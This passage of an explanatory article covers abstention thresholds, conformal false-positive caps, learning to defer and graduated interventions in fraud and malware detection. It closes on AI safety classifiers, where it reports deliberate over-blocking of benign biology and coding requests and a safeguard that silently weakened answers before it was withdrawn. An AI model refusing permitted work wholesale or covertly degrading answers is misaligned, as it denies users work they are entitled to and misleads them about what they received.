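If human review costs 40 per payment, the band of scores sent to review disappears, because the better choice between blocking and allowing has an expected cost of no more than 40 even for the most doubtful payment. The band's lower limit usually affects the review workload more than its upper limit, since most payments are honest and have low scores.

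Waiting adds a cost that depends on what happens to the item in the meantime. If the shop holds the payment and the delay costs it 10 for each honest customer, a review costs 5 + 10 × (1 − p) and the band shrinks slightly, to between 0.07 and 0.875. If the item stays active and a threat does 60 of its 200 in damage before the reviewer reaches it, a review costs 5 + 60p and the band ends at 0.41. The system should then block many items that it would otherwise have sent to a person. Ransomware can do nearly all its damage in minutes, so reviewing a file that is already running costs 5 + 200p, which is always more than allowing it.

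The rule only requires knowing which side of each limit the probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, so payments at 0.93 and 0.99 get the same treatment. But a badly wrong probability leads to the wrong choice. For example, if a model is trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments, the shop would block many payments it should allow, unless it corrects the scores for the true base rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

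Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rate of abstention. Suppose a system abstains whenever its chance of error exceeds 10%, and lowering that limit to 9% makes it abstain on another 2% of items. Those items had an error chance of about 9.5%, so the change removes errors on 0.19% of all items. Adding up such steps gives the whole error rate without any labels. That would be very useful for blocked payments, whose true labels are never known, but it works only if the system's probability estimates are right.

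### Coverage and selective risk

Many operators can't put a price on a wrongful block. They can instead fix the number of items their reviewers can handle and minimise the errors on the rest, or fix an acceptable error rate and let the classifier decide as many items as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's: rank items by the expected cost of the best guess, and abstain beyond some cut-off. The two quantities involved are:

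coverage = items the classifier decides ÷ all items

selective risk = cost of its errors on those items ÷ number of those items

If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate on the items the classifier decides. A risk–coverage curve shows how this rate changes with coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) draws one for a medical test. To draw the curve, an evaluator sorts a set of labelled test items by the classifier's confidence, highest first, calculates the error rate for the first item, then for the first two, and so on, and plots each rate against the share of items included.

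Suppose there are ten payments, and the classifier is wrong about the sixth, ninth and tenth in order of confidence.

| Coverage | Errors among decided payments | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 100% | 3 | 30% |

A shop that tolerates an error rate of 15% could let the classifier decide 80% of payments. With a perfect ranking, the three errors would come last and the risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. With a useless ranking, the curve would be roughly flat at 30%, and abstaining would only create work. The shop can catch the error on the sixth payment only by also reviewing the seventh and eighth, which the classifier got right.

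Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which can mislead. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes that this area reflects both the quality of the ranking and the classifier's overall accuracy, and that subtracting the best possible area doesn't fully separate the two. Counting all errors equally is a bigger problem for threat classifiers, because when threats are rare, a program that allows everything has a very low selective risk.

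Abstention also changes the mix of items that the classifier decides. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, including seven with two classes, one much rarer than the other. When classifiers decided 70% of items, 11 of the methods left the rare class with less than half its normal share of the decided items. If threats made up 20% of all items, they would then be under 10% of the decided items and at least 43% of those sent to reviewers. An operator may want threats to go to reviewers, but this shift makes the classifier look better at recognising threats than it is. The paper also warns that reviewers may come to treat the abstention itself as a sign of guilt.

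### A cap on false positives

Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, can limit the false-positive rate using only the order of the classifier's scores, without relying on its probabilities.

1. Train the classifier and make no further changes to it.
2. Score n items that are known to be harmless and were not in the training data.
3. Score the new item, and count how many of the harmless ones score at least as high. Call this number k.
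4. Calculate the p-value, (1 + k) ÷ (n + 1).
5. Block the item only if the p-value is no higher than the chosen limit.

With 999 known harmless items and a limit of 0.1%, k has to be zero, so the system may block a new item only if its score exceeds all 999. If the new item is harmless, it is one of 1,000 harmless items, each equally likely to have the highest score. The chance of a wrongful block is therefore at most one in 1,000.

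A strict limit on false alarms requires many harmless examples. With 500 examples, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%, so the system could never block anything under a 0.1% limit. The detector in the first worked example needed a rate of 11 false alarms per million to reach 90% precision, and guaranteeing that rate would take about 91,000 known harmless files.

The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless item, not the probability that the item is harmless. Precision still depends on the base rate. The cap also doesn't guarantee any detection, since a system that never blocks would satisfy it.

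The guarantee has a further weakness, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) identify in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. It holds only on average over all the samples of harmless items that a company might have collected. A company has just one sample, which may be unrepresentative. With 999 items and a 0.1% limit, there is a 14% chance that the true false-positive rate is above 0.2%. Bates and colleagues give a stricter version that holds for at least a chosen share of companies, such as 95%, but it can catch fewer threats.

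In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the method on public email collections, with 2,000 known harmless messages and a limit of 1%. They compared it with the usual practice of choosing a threshold on past labelled data. The classifiers were BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, and two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both since superseded. They asked the general-purpose models for the probability that a message was phishing.

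| Classifier | False-positive rate, usual threshold | False-positive rate, conformal | Bad email caught, usual threshold | Bad email caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal limit held for all three classifiers, but it made GPT-4o nearly useless. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so many messages tied and the threshold had to move past a whole group of them at once. Averaging three varied answers per message produced 105 different scores and raised the share of bad email caught to 73%, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

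Bista and colleagues also use the p-value to choose between four actions. The system lets a message through if its p-value is above 10%, sends it to an analyst if the value is between 1% and 10%, and sends it to a specialist if the value is between 0.5% and 1%. At 0.5% or below, the system blocks the message automatically, but staff can reverse the block.

### Why a new harmless category breaks the cap

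The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines as the condition that the distribution of the examples doesn't depend on their order. This means nobody could tell from the harmless items alone which came first. A new compiler violates this condition, because all the files built with it arrive after the company has collected its sample.

Canale's results for MalConv show how much this can matter. A conformal limit of 0.1% set on harmless files from familiar toolchains would have permitted roughly the threshold at which MalConv flagged 0.09% of them, but 29.9% of those from the unseen toolchain. If the new toolchain then produced 2% of all harmless files, the overall false-positive rate would be:

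0.98 × 0.09% + 0.02 × 29.9% ≈ 0.7%

The overall false-positive rate would then be seven times the 0.1% limit, and developers who use the new toolchain would see a rate of 30%. According to Bista and colleagues, a change in the harmless items can raise the limit by at most the size of the change, here from 0.1% to 2.1%, but nobody knows that size in advance. In their test, BERT's false-positive rate rose to 2.1% under a 1% limit when the known harmless email came from one collection and the new email from another. Claude stayed within the limit whichever collection supplied the known email.

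Several methods try to relax the assumption. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give recent examples more weight, which reduces the loss when the data drift. This should help with gradual change, but on the day a compiler is released there are no examples of its output to weight. Another approach gives more weight to past items that resemble current traffic, but *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) found that this became unstable when network traffic changed severely.

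Monitoring the p-values can also fail to reveal the problem. The p-values of harmless items should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an uneven spread is a warning. But *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the spread can stay perfectly even after a drastic change in the data.

### Learning where the reviewer is better

Chow's rule assumes that every review costs the same, but reviewers make mistakes, and more often on some kinds of items than others. If the shop's reviewer is wrong about 10% of payments, a review costs 5 + 0.1 × 50 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × 200p, or 10 + 15p. The review band then runs from 0.05 to 0.62. For a new kind of card on which the reviewer is wrong 40% of the time, the band runs only from 0.18 to 0.23. The classifier should therefore decide most of those payments itself, even when it is quite unsure.

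*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) turns this idea into a training method called learning to defer. Its example is a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. The model would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer. The method trains the model to minimise the combined errors of the model on the cases it decides and the reviewer on the cases it passes on. The paper also proves that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every item.

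Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to do this with a standard neural network. The network gets one extra output, "defer", alongside its usual classes. For each training example, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = −log(share given to the correct class) − log(share given to "defer"), with the second term counted only if the reviewer was right

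With enough data and a flexible enough network, the network learns the best possible policy, deferring whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as its own best guess. Suppose a payment has a 70% chance of being fraudulent, and the reviewer is right about such payments 90% of the time. The ideal network gives 0.37 to "fraud", 0.16 to "honest" and 0.47 to "defer", so it defers. If the reviewer were right only 60% of the time, the network would give 0.44 to "fraud" and 0.38 to "defer", so it would classify the payment as fraud itself.

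It is simpler to train the classifier first, estimate the reviewer's accuracy separately, and compare the two, but Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this fails. The data contain two groups, the reviewer is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. When the classifier is trained alone, its line is a compromise between the groups and fits neither. Training it together with the deferral rule sends the larger group to the reviewer and fits the line to the smaller one. The jointly trained classifier never learns to handle the items it defers, which can be a problem if reviewers are busy or absent.

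Both methods need past items for which the reviewer's answer and the correct answer are known. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach so that the system also chooses which information the reviewer receives, but the extended method still learns from labelled records. An unseen category has no such records, so the system can only predict that the reviewer will do about as well as on the past items that the new ones resemble.

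### DRMD, a detector that learns to reject

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, trained an Android malware detector to decide when to abstain. As each app arrives, DRMD classifies it as harmless, classifies it as malware, or rejects it and sends it to a person for labelling. Earlier systems typically picked out the most uncertain apps at the end of each month. DRMD learns by reinforcement, receiving a reward or penalty after each choice.

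DRMD, a malware detector, receives a reward for a correct verdict and an equal penalty for a wrong one. Both are ten times larger for malware, which makes up about 10% of the apps, and both are larger for newer apps so that the detector gives them more weight. If DRMD declines to classify an app it would have judged correctly, it receives a penalty ten times the reward it missed. If it would have been wrong, it receives a reward of one tenth of the penalty it avoided. McFadden and colleagues also tested a fixed penalty of 0, 0.1 or 1 each time the detector declined. Without the reward for avoided errors, the detector never declined.

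The experiments used two collections of apps, one with 259,230 from 2014 to 2018 and one with 159,839 from 2021 to 2023. The detector was trained on the first year of each collection and tested on the later years. Each app was described in two ways, once with 10,000 features and once with 379. The score was the average over the test months of F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision with the share of malware caught.

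DRMD beat the best of three conventional classifiers in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 18.7 points on average, when each was allowed the same number of rejections. The gain averaged 33 points with 379 features, where DRMD rejected more than 550 apps a month, but only about 4 points with 10,000 features. On the newer apps, having more features improved DRMD's score more than rejecting more apps did. Its best score was 67 with 10,000 features and 54 with 379, even though it rejected about 12 times as many apps with 379.

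Most of the gain also seems to come from how DRMD learns to classify, not from learning when to abstain. McFadden and colleagues trained another version without the reject action and removed its most uncertain apps at the end of each month. On the newer apps with 10,000 features, that version scored 63 with 50 rejections a month, while full DRMD scored 67 with 53. On the older apps, both scored 61, with 200 rejections for the version without the reject action and about 240 for full DRMD. Learned rejection therefore helped on the newer apps and made no clear difference on the older ones. Full DRMD still has the advantage of deciding on each app as it arrives, which matters for a system that has to act at once.

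Raising the penalty for rejection from 0 to 1 cut monthly rejections from 80 to 45 on the newer apps, with 10,000 features, but hardly changed the number on the older apps, with 379 features. An operator therefore can't rely on such a penalty to keep the reviewers' workload within a set limit. Attackers can also send borderline items to overload the reviewers.

### Confidence is least reliable where it matters most

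All these methods abstain when the classifier's confidence is low, but a classifier may assign high confidence to a wrong answer when it meets a category missing from its training data. Under the shop's costs, Chow's rule would have blocked all of the roughly 650 harmless files that MalConv scored above 0.999, without sending any for review.

*VX-One* (2026) found the same problem with network attacks. Each test left one family of attacks out of the training data. On one set of traffic, the system's median confidence was at least 99.9% for five of the seven omitted families. Even when it had to abstain below 99% confidence, it abstained on only 18% of these attacks on average, and it mostly classified the omitted family as normal traffic. These errors were false negatives, unlike MalConv's false positives, but in both cases the system's confidence was too high to trigger a request for help.

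A classifier can fail in this way even when it isn't missing a whole category. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models on increasingly distorted images. Abstaining on the least confident 10% improved accuracy when distortion was mild, but the benefit shrank to zero as the distortion increased. At that point, abstaining lowered accuracy for the most overconfident models, because they discarded more correct answers than wrong ones.

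*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention on malware. Herzog and colleagues tested ten Android classifiers on 30 months of new apps, retraining them monthly and letting them abstain on between 50 and 400 apps a month. Abstention lowered most classifiers' F1 on the apps they still decided. The classifier with the highest F1 was never the one that ranked its own errors most reliably, so an operator who chooses a detector by its accuracy may get one that abstains on the wrong items.

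All four versions of Transcendent, which withholds a verdict when an app is unusual for its supposed class, were exceptions and improved at every budget. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) explains that Transcendent measures how unusual an app is separately from the classifier's decision. The objection is therefore strongest for abstention based on a classifier's own confidence and for sudden changes. Abstention can still help over months of gradual drift if it relies on a good measure of doubt.

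### Three partial remedies

Since Transcendent did well with a separate measure, one remedy is to add a novelty score and send unfamiliar items to review, however confident the classifier is. Sending them to review is much better than blocking them, because the penalty is 5 for a mistaken review and 50 for a mistaken block. But Herzog and colleagues found that CADE, which looks for apps far from the centre of every known class, made most of its errors on apps at ordinary distances, which it did not flag. A novelty score that works also sends every harmless new release to the reviewers.

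An ensemble consists of several trained models and abstains when they disagree. Unlike simple rescaling, this can change which items look doubtful. In the benchmark of 18 methods, ensembles were generally the best at refusing images made of random noise, but the best ensemble still accepted 22% of them on average. No method rejected all the noise on every dataset. Random noise is an easy case because it looks like nothing in the training data. Programs built with a new compiler are probably harder, because models trained on the same files can all learn the same shortcut, like the one MalConv learned, and then agree on the wrong verdict.

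Recalibration adjusts the scores so that, for instance, 90% of items with a score of 0.90 really are threats. The most common version, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T, which never changes the order of the scores. With T = 2, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.97, which is still above the shop's limit for blocking. A T of about 3.2 would bring it below 0.90 and send the file to a reviewer, along with every piece of real malware that had the same score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) confirmed on a standard set of images that temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate without improving the choice of items to abstain on. Recalibration also needs labelled examples, which don't exist for a new category.

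Basing abstention on how much evidence exists for a category is more dependable than basing it on the classifier's confidence. Bista and colleagues recommend collecting at least 1,000 known harmless examples before relying on a conformal limit, and having people review everything until then. An operator could apply this separately to each compiler, publisher or type of card. Under a 0.1% limit, the system could not block any file from a new compiler until it had 999 harmless files built with that compiler, even if the classifier scored every file at 0.999. This would have protected the files that MalConv misjudged, but it would also have required many reviews and slowed the response to malware built with the same compiler. It works only if the system can identify the category without the classifier's help, and an attacker may be able to fake a compiler's marks.

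## What can a system do between allowing and blocking?

A system can log an item, warn people about it, ask for more proof, hold it for a check, or provide a limited version of what someone asked for. These actions harm an innocent person less than a block and are usually easier to undo, so weaker evidence can justify them. Companies therefore apply them to many more people, some of whom never find out.

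### From a log entry to a ban

The table lists the common actions in rough order of the harm they do to an innocent person.

| Action | What an innocent person loses | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Log the item | Some privacy | The record expires |
| Warn | A few seconds | The person clicks past the warning |
| Ask for more proof | A minute, or the whole transaction if the proof fails | The person supplies the proof |
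| Delay | Hours or days | Someone releases the item |
| Quarantine | Use of a file or message | Someone restores the stored copy |
| Restrict | Some functions, or part of an audience | Someone lifts the limit |
| Delete | The item | Only a backup can bring it back |
| Ban | The account and everything that depends on it | An appeal succeeds |

Delaying a transaction can do more harm than blocking one, depending on the circumstances. A refused card payment does little harm if the customer has a second card, but someone can lose a house because a bank transfer was delayed for three days.

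When a system only logs or warns, the item usually still goes through, so the company can learn later whether it was harmful. Before letting a new detection act, the company can therefore run it in logging mode for a few weeks and count the harmless items it would have acted on.

### Why a reversible action needs less evidence

Let p be the probability that an item is a threat, h the damage it does if nobody intervenes, e the share of that damage the action prevents, and c the cost of the action to an innocent person. The action is better than doing nothing when p × e × h exceeds (1 − p) × c, or:

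p > c ÷ (c + e × h)

The cost c depends on how quickly someone reverses a mistake, and on whether anyone does:

c = immediate cost + (cost per hour × hours until undone) + (chance it is never undone × permanent loss)

Suppose a malicious file does 200 in damage, quarantine prevents all of it, and the owner of a harmless program loses 1 for each hour it is quarantined. If the owner gets the program back after two hours, the loss from a false positive, c, is 2, and the system should quarantine anything with a probability of being malicious above 1%. If it takes three days, c is 72 and the threshold rises to 26%. If most owners get the program back within two hours but 5% never notice what happened and lose 500 each, the average loss rises by 25 and the threshold becomes 12%, so the ability to undo a quarantine justifies a low threshold only if the people affected know they need to use it.

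When several actions are available, the system should choose the one with the lowest expected cost, as it did when it could only give a verdict or request a review. The next table compares the actions for a bank transfer that would lose 1,000 if it were fraudulent, using invented costs and success rates.

| Action | Cost to an honest customer | Share of fraud prevented | Best when the probability of fraud is |
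|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 0% | below 0.3% |
| Warn | 1 | 30% | 0.3% to 1% |
| Check identity | 4 | 60% | 1% to 5% |
| Hold | 20 | 90% | 5% to 23% |
| Refuse | 50 | 100% | above 23% |

A bank that could only allow or refuse payments would refuse every payment with a fraud risk above 4.8%. With milder actions available, it can use those instead of refusing payments between 4.8% and 23%. But it also interferes with payments between 0.3% and 4.8%, which it would otherwise have allowed.

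### Quarantine and bulk undo

Microsoft Defender can undo most of its automatic actions. Microsoft's guidance on false positives lists quarantining a file, stopping a service and disabling a driver among the reversible actions. An administrator can reverse many past actions at once, or restore a wrongly quarantined file on every device that lost it.

Some actions can't be undone. Staff can't reverse actions they take through Live Response, a tool for working on a machine remotely. A file that Defender quarantined as a possible network threat may also be unrecoverable, for example because the login that gave access to it has expired. An undo command also has to reach the machine. In 2010, McAfee's software quarantined svchost.exe on many computers rather than deleting it, but those computers were no longer on the network and couldn't receive a command to restore the file.

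Microsoft advises customers who encounter a false positive to add an exception for the affected file rather than turn off automatic responses. This is reasonable if someone finds the errors quickly. Until recently, Defender for companies ran automated investigations as a separate process, which gave each piece of evidence a verdict of malicious, suspicious or no threat found. The process then acted by itself or waited for approval, depending on the customer's settings.

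In September 2026, Microsoft merged these investigations into Defender's always-on antivirus protection (Microsoft, 2026). Staff can no longer start an investigation manually, and Microsoft warned that investigations would no longer appear as a separate type in reports. Protection becomes more uniform because it no longer depends on customers setting up a separate process. But the reporting change could make it slower for administrators to find and undo wrong actions.

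### Checks and delays on payments

An extra identity check is more useful than a plain delay because it produces new evidence. When a card payment looks doubtful, the cardholder's bank can ask for a fingerprint or a one-time code. Suppose 5% of doubtful payments are fraudulent, and 95% of honest customers pass the check but only 10% of thieves do. The fraud rate is then 0.6% among payments that pass and 49% among those that fail. About half of the people who fail are therefore honest customers, who might have a flat battery or an old phone number on file. A failed check may justify refusing the payment, but it doesn't justify closing the account.

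Identity checks don't help when a criminal has persuaded the customer to pay, because the real customer passes them. Britain addresses these scams by letting banks delay suspicious payments. Banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day, but the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, let them hold a suspicious one until the end of the fourth business day after the order. To do this, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer by the end of the first business day after the order. It may use the extra time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, who can help it decide. It must also tell the customer about the delay and the reasons, unless the law forbids this, and cover any resulting interest and charges.

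The requirement to make enquiries matters most, because if nobody learns anything during a hold, the bank only makes the same guess later. The compensation is less complete. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 transfers, of which 50 are scams worth £5,000 each, and persuades half of the victims not to pay. It saves £125,000 and makes 950 honest customers wait. The holds are worthwhile if waiting costs those customers less than about £132 each on average.

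Most customers whose payments are delayed will lose almost nothing. But a buyer whose deposit arrives three days late can lose the house, and a small firm can miss its payroll. Compensation for interest and charges would cover little of either loss. A fraud score doesn't measure this kind of harm, so the bank has to ask what each payment is for and when it is due, and check the urgent ones first.

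### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

AI services can also hand a suspicious request to a less capable model. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one language model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations. Separate classifiers screen requests to Fable for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When they detect one of these, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Anthropic described this fallback as "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

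Software that calls Fable directly gets a fallback only if its developer asks for one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the programming interface blocks the request by default and returns the category of the reason. The same false positive can slightly worsen an answer in the app but produce an error message in a developer's product.

Anthropic set the classifiers to act on very little evidence, which fits the formula above. A missed request might help someone build a biological weapon, so h is very large, while c is only the difference between two good answers. If h were a million times c, a one-in-a-million chance that a request was dangerous would be enough to justify a fallback.

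On a scale from clearly benign to clearly harmful requests, Anthropic sets the classifier's boundary well inside the benign part, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this zone of deliberate over-blocking a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It also acknowledges that a stricter classifier, added at the end of June, flagged a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding.

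Anthropic has published four categories of cybersecurity requests, ordered by risk. Its classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, where a professional attacks a client's system to find its weaknesses. "Low-risk dual use" includes looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic isn't very worried about these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. Debugging and patching count as benign, and any blocks there are likely to be false positives.

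In biology, the margin initially covered nearly the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and says the alternative would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. These figures are compatible because most people don't ask about biology, so the average could be low even though a biology student would have triggered the safeguards all day.

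### The safeguard that users couldn't see

One of Fable's safeguards originally made its answers to certain requests deliberately worse without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the safeguard covered requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

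AI researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, noticed within hours and objected loudly. The next day a spokesperson apologised and said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June Anthropic had replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

The hidden safeguard would have affected 0.03% of requests, or 300 in a million, far fewer than the biology classifier. But a false positive does more harm when it is hidden. A researcher who receives a weakened answer may conclude that the idea was bad or that the model isn't good enough, and won't know to rephrase the question, try another model or complain. The company then has no complaints to learn from.

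Each visible refusal helps an attacker work out where the boundary lies, and an attacker who sees a fallback can reword the request until it gets through. This is a good reason to keep the exact rule secret but a much weaker reason to hide the action itself, since the operator can tell users that a weaker model answered without revealing what triggered the switch.

### What "85% fewer fallbacks" measures

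In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguard. The classifier is trained from a "constitution", a set of written rules on which content to allor block. Anthropic rewrote these rules to exempt benign uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment on them. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules and checked that it still reacted to dangerous requests. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People could now ask Fable to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

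The 85% figure is the reduction in fallbacks, not in errors. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 10 of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all 10 harmful requests or only 5. Telling these cases apart requires the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no miss rate.

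The starting point also makes the improvement look large. If Fable did fall back on almost every biology question at launch, an 85% cut still leaves fallbacks on about one in seven, assuming people ask the same mix of questions. In August, Anthropic said the cut applied to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* said it applied to fallbacks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true if such requests caused nearly all the fallbacks, but the September figure doesn't show whether fallbacks fell for professional researchers.

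The two common meanings of "false positive" can give different results when a classifier blocks a researcher. Anthropic uses the term for blocks on content that the classifier isn't supposed to cover. A vaccine developer's question about growing a virus falls within the classifier's scope, so blocking it counts as correct. In the sense used for files and payments, the same block is a false positive because the developer means no harm. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

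A change of scope can look like a gain in accuracy, as it did with Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. Part of the drop came from Anthropic letting Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it had previously restricted. Another part may only have reversed the effect of the tightening in June. Anthropic still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers need to do more often because they lack the source code.

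The evidence on misses is better in cybersecurity than in biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the classifiers reached the top of the scale in a test of how many harmful cyber requests they flag. This is reassuring for the kinds of request tested, but a classifier with a miss rate of 0.3% could still get a perfect score on 1,000 examples. On purely defensive coding tasks, Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked much less than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's.

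How much a fallback affects an innocent user depends on the task. On a set of difficult exam questions without tools, Anthropic measured scores of 60.9% for Fable 5.1 and 56.6% for Opus 5, so someone with a single question loses little. On scientific research tasks that a model carries out by computer, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. Falling back to Opus 5 on those tasks could nearly halve the chance of success, and professional biologists are the users who still get fallbacks.

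A system can also stop a long task. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) mentions users whose sessions were cut off midway because of benign requests. In one of Anthropic's computer-use tests, any task in which the safeguards intervened scored zero.

### A first stage that only escalates

An AI service can also avoid wrongful refusals by making its first classifier unable to refuse anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cascade, which Anthropic built to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage uses little computing power and screens every exchange between a user and the model. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which is more accurate but uses more computing power, and the system can refuse only at that point. A false alarm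 in the first stage uses some extra computing time, but the user usually notices nothing, so the designers can set that stage's threshold very low.

In one version, the first stage was a language model about a third as expensive as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, so the final version replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation. It scores each word or part of a word, and the system uses a running average of the scores so that one alarming term can't set it off.

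For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both opinions:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Combining the probe with a separate classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe would have worked poorly alone because it flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers.

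Anthropic tested the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the whole system would have refused 500, or 0.05%. If the probe had refused exchanges on its own at the same threshold, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

Anthropic had reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for its 2025 system, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that older design for comparison, it refused 0.073%. Most of the difference between the reported 0.38% and the newer system's rate therefore can't be due to the cascade.

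| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refused traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single, more thorough classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version refused slightly more often than the earlier cascade. Its main gain was an eightfold reduction in cost. This also helps with false positives, because a company that can afford a careful second check is less likely to act on the first result alone.

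As with the fallbacks, the refusal rate doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong. If only five exchanges in a million were dangerous, at least 495 of the 500 refusals would be wrong, even though nearly all harmless exchanges would still go through. A cascade also can't recover what its first stage misses. If the first stage catches 99% of dangerous exchanges and the second recognises 95% of those, the system catches 94%. The second stage helps only if it doesn't repeat the first stage's error.

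### The same request from a different person

Some requests remain ambiguous no matter how accurate the classifier is. Anthropic notes that legitimate penetration testing differs from an attack in who is doing it and under what authorisation, and the text of a request can't prove either. A system can get that information by verifying the user.

Verifying users changes the base rate of harmful intent. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public who ask a certain virology question intends harm, but only one in a million of the scientists Anthropic has verified does. If the service blocks whenever the risk exceeds one in 100,000, it should block the public and answer the verified scientists, even though both groups typed the same words.

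Anthropic has two verification programmes that adjust safeguards for particular users. The Cyber Verification Program gives people who do defensive security work access to some Opus and Sonnet models with looser cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and keeps the other safeguards in place.

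So far, this has helped few of the people who need it. Anthropic promised biology access within "the coming weeks" when it launched Fable in June, and by September it had enrolled the first participants. Mythos 5.1 was then open only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic limited biologists and chemists to Opus models even under a discounted plan for scientists.

Verification also shifts the burden of proof to the user. An established laboratory can easily document its work, but a student, an independent researcher or a scientist in a country outside the programme may have nothing acceptable to show. Verified accounts also become more valuable to steal, so the service must keep monitoring them. Still, for dual-use work, verification is the only one of these measures that can give legitimate experts the full model while keeping the threshold strict for unverified users.

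### When mild actions add up

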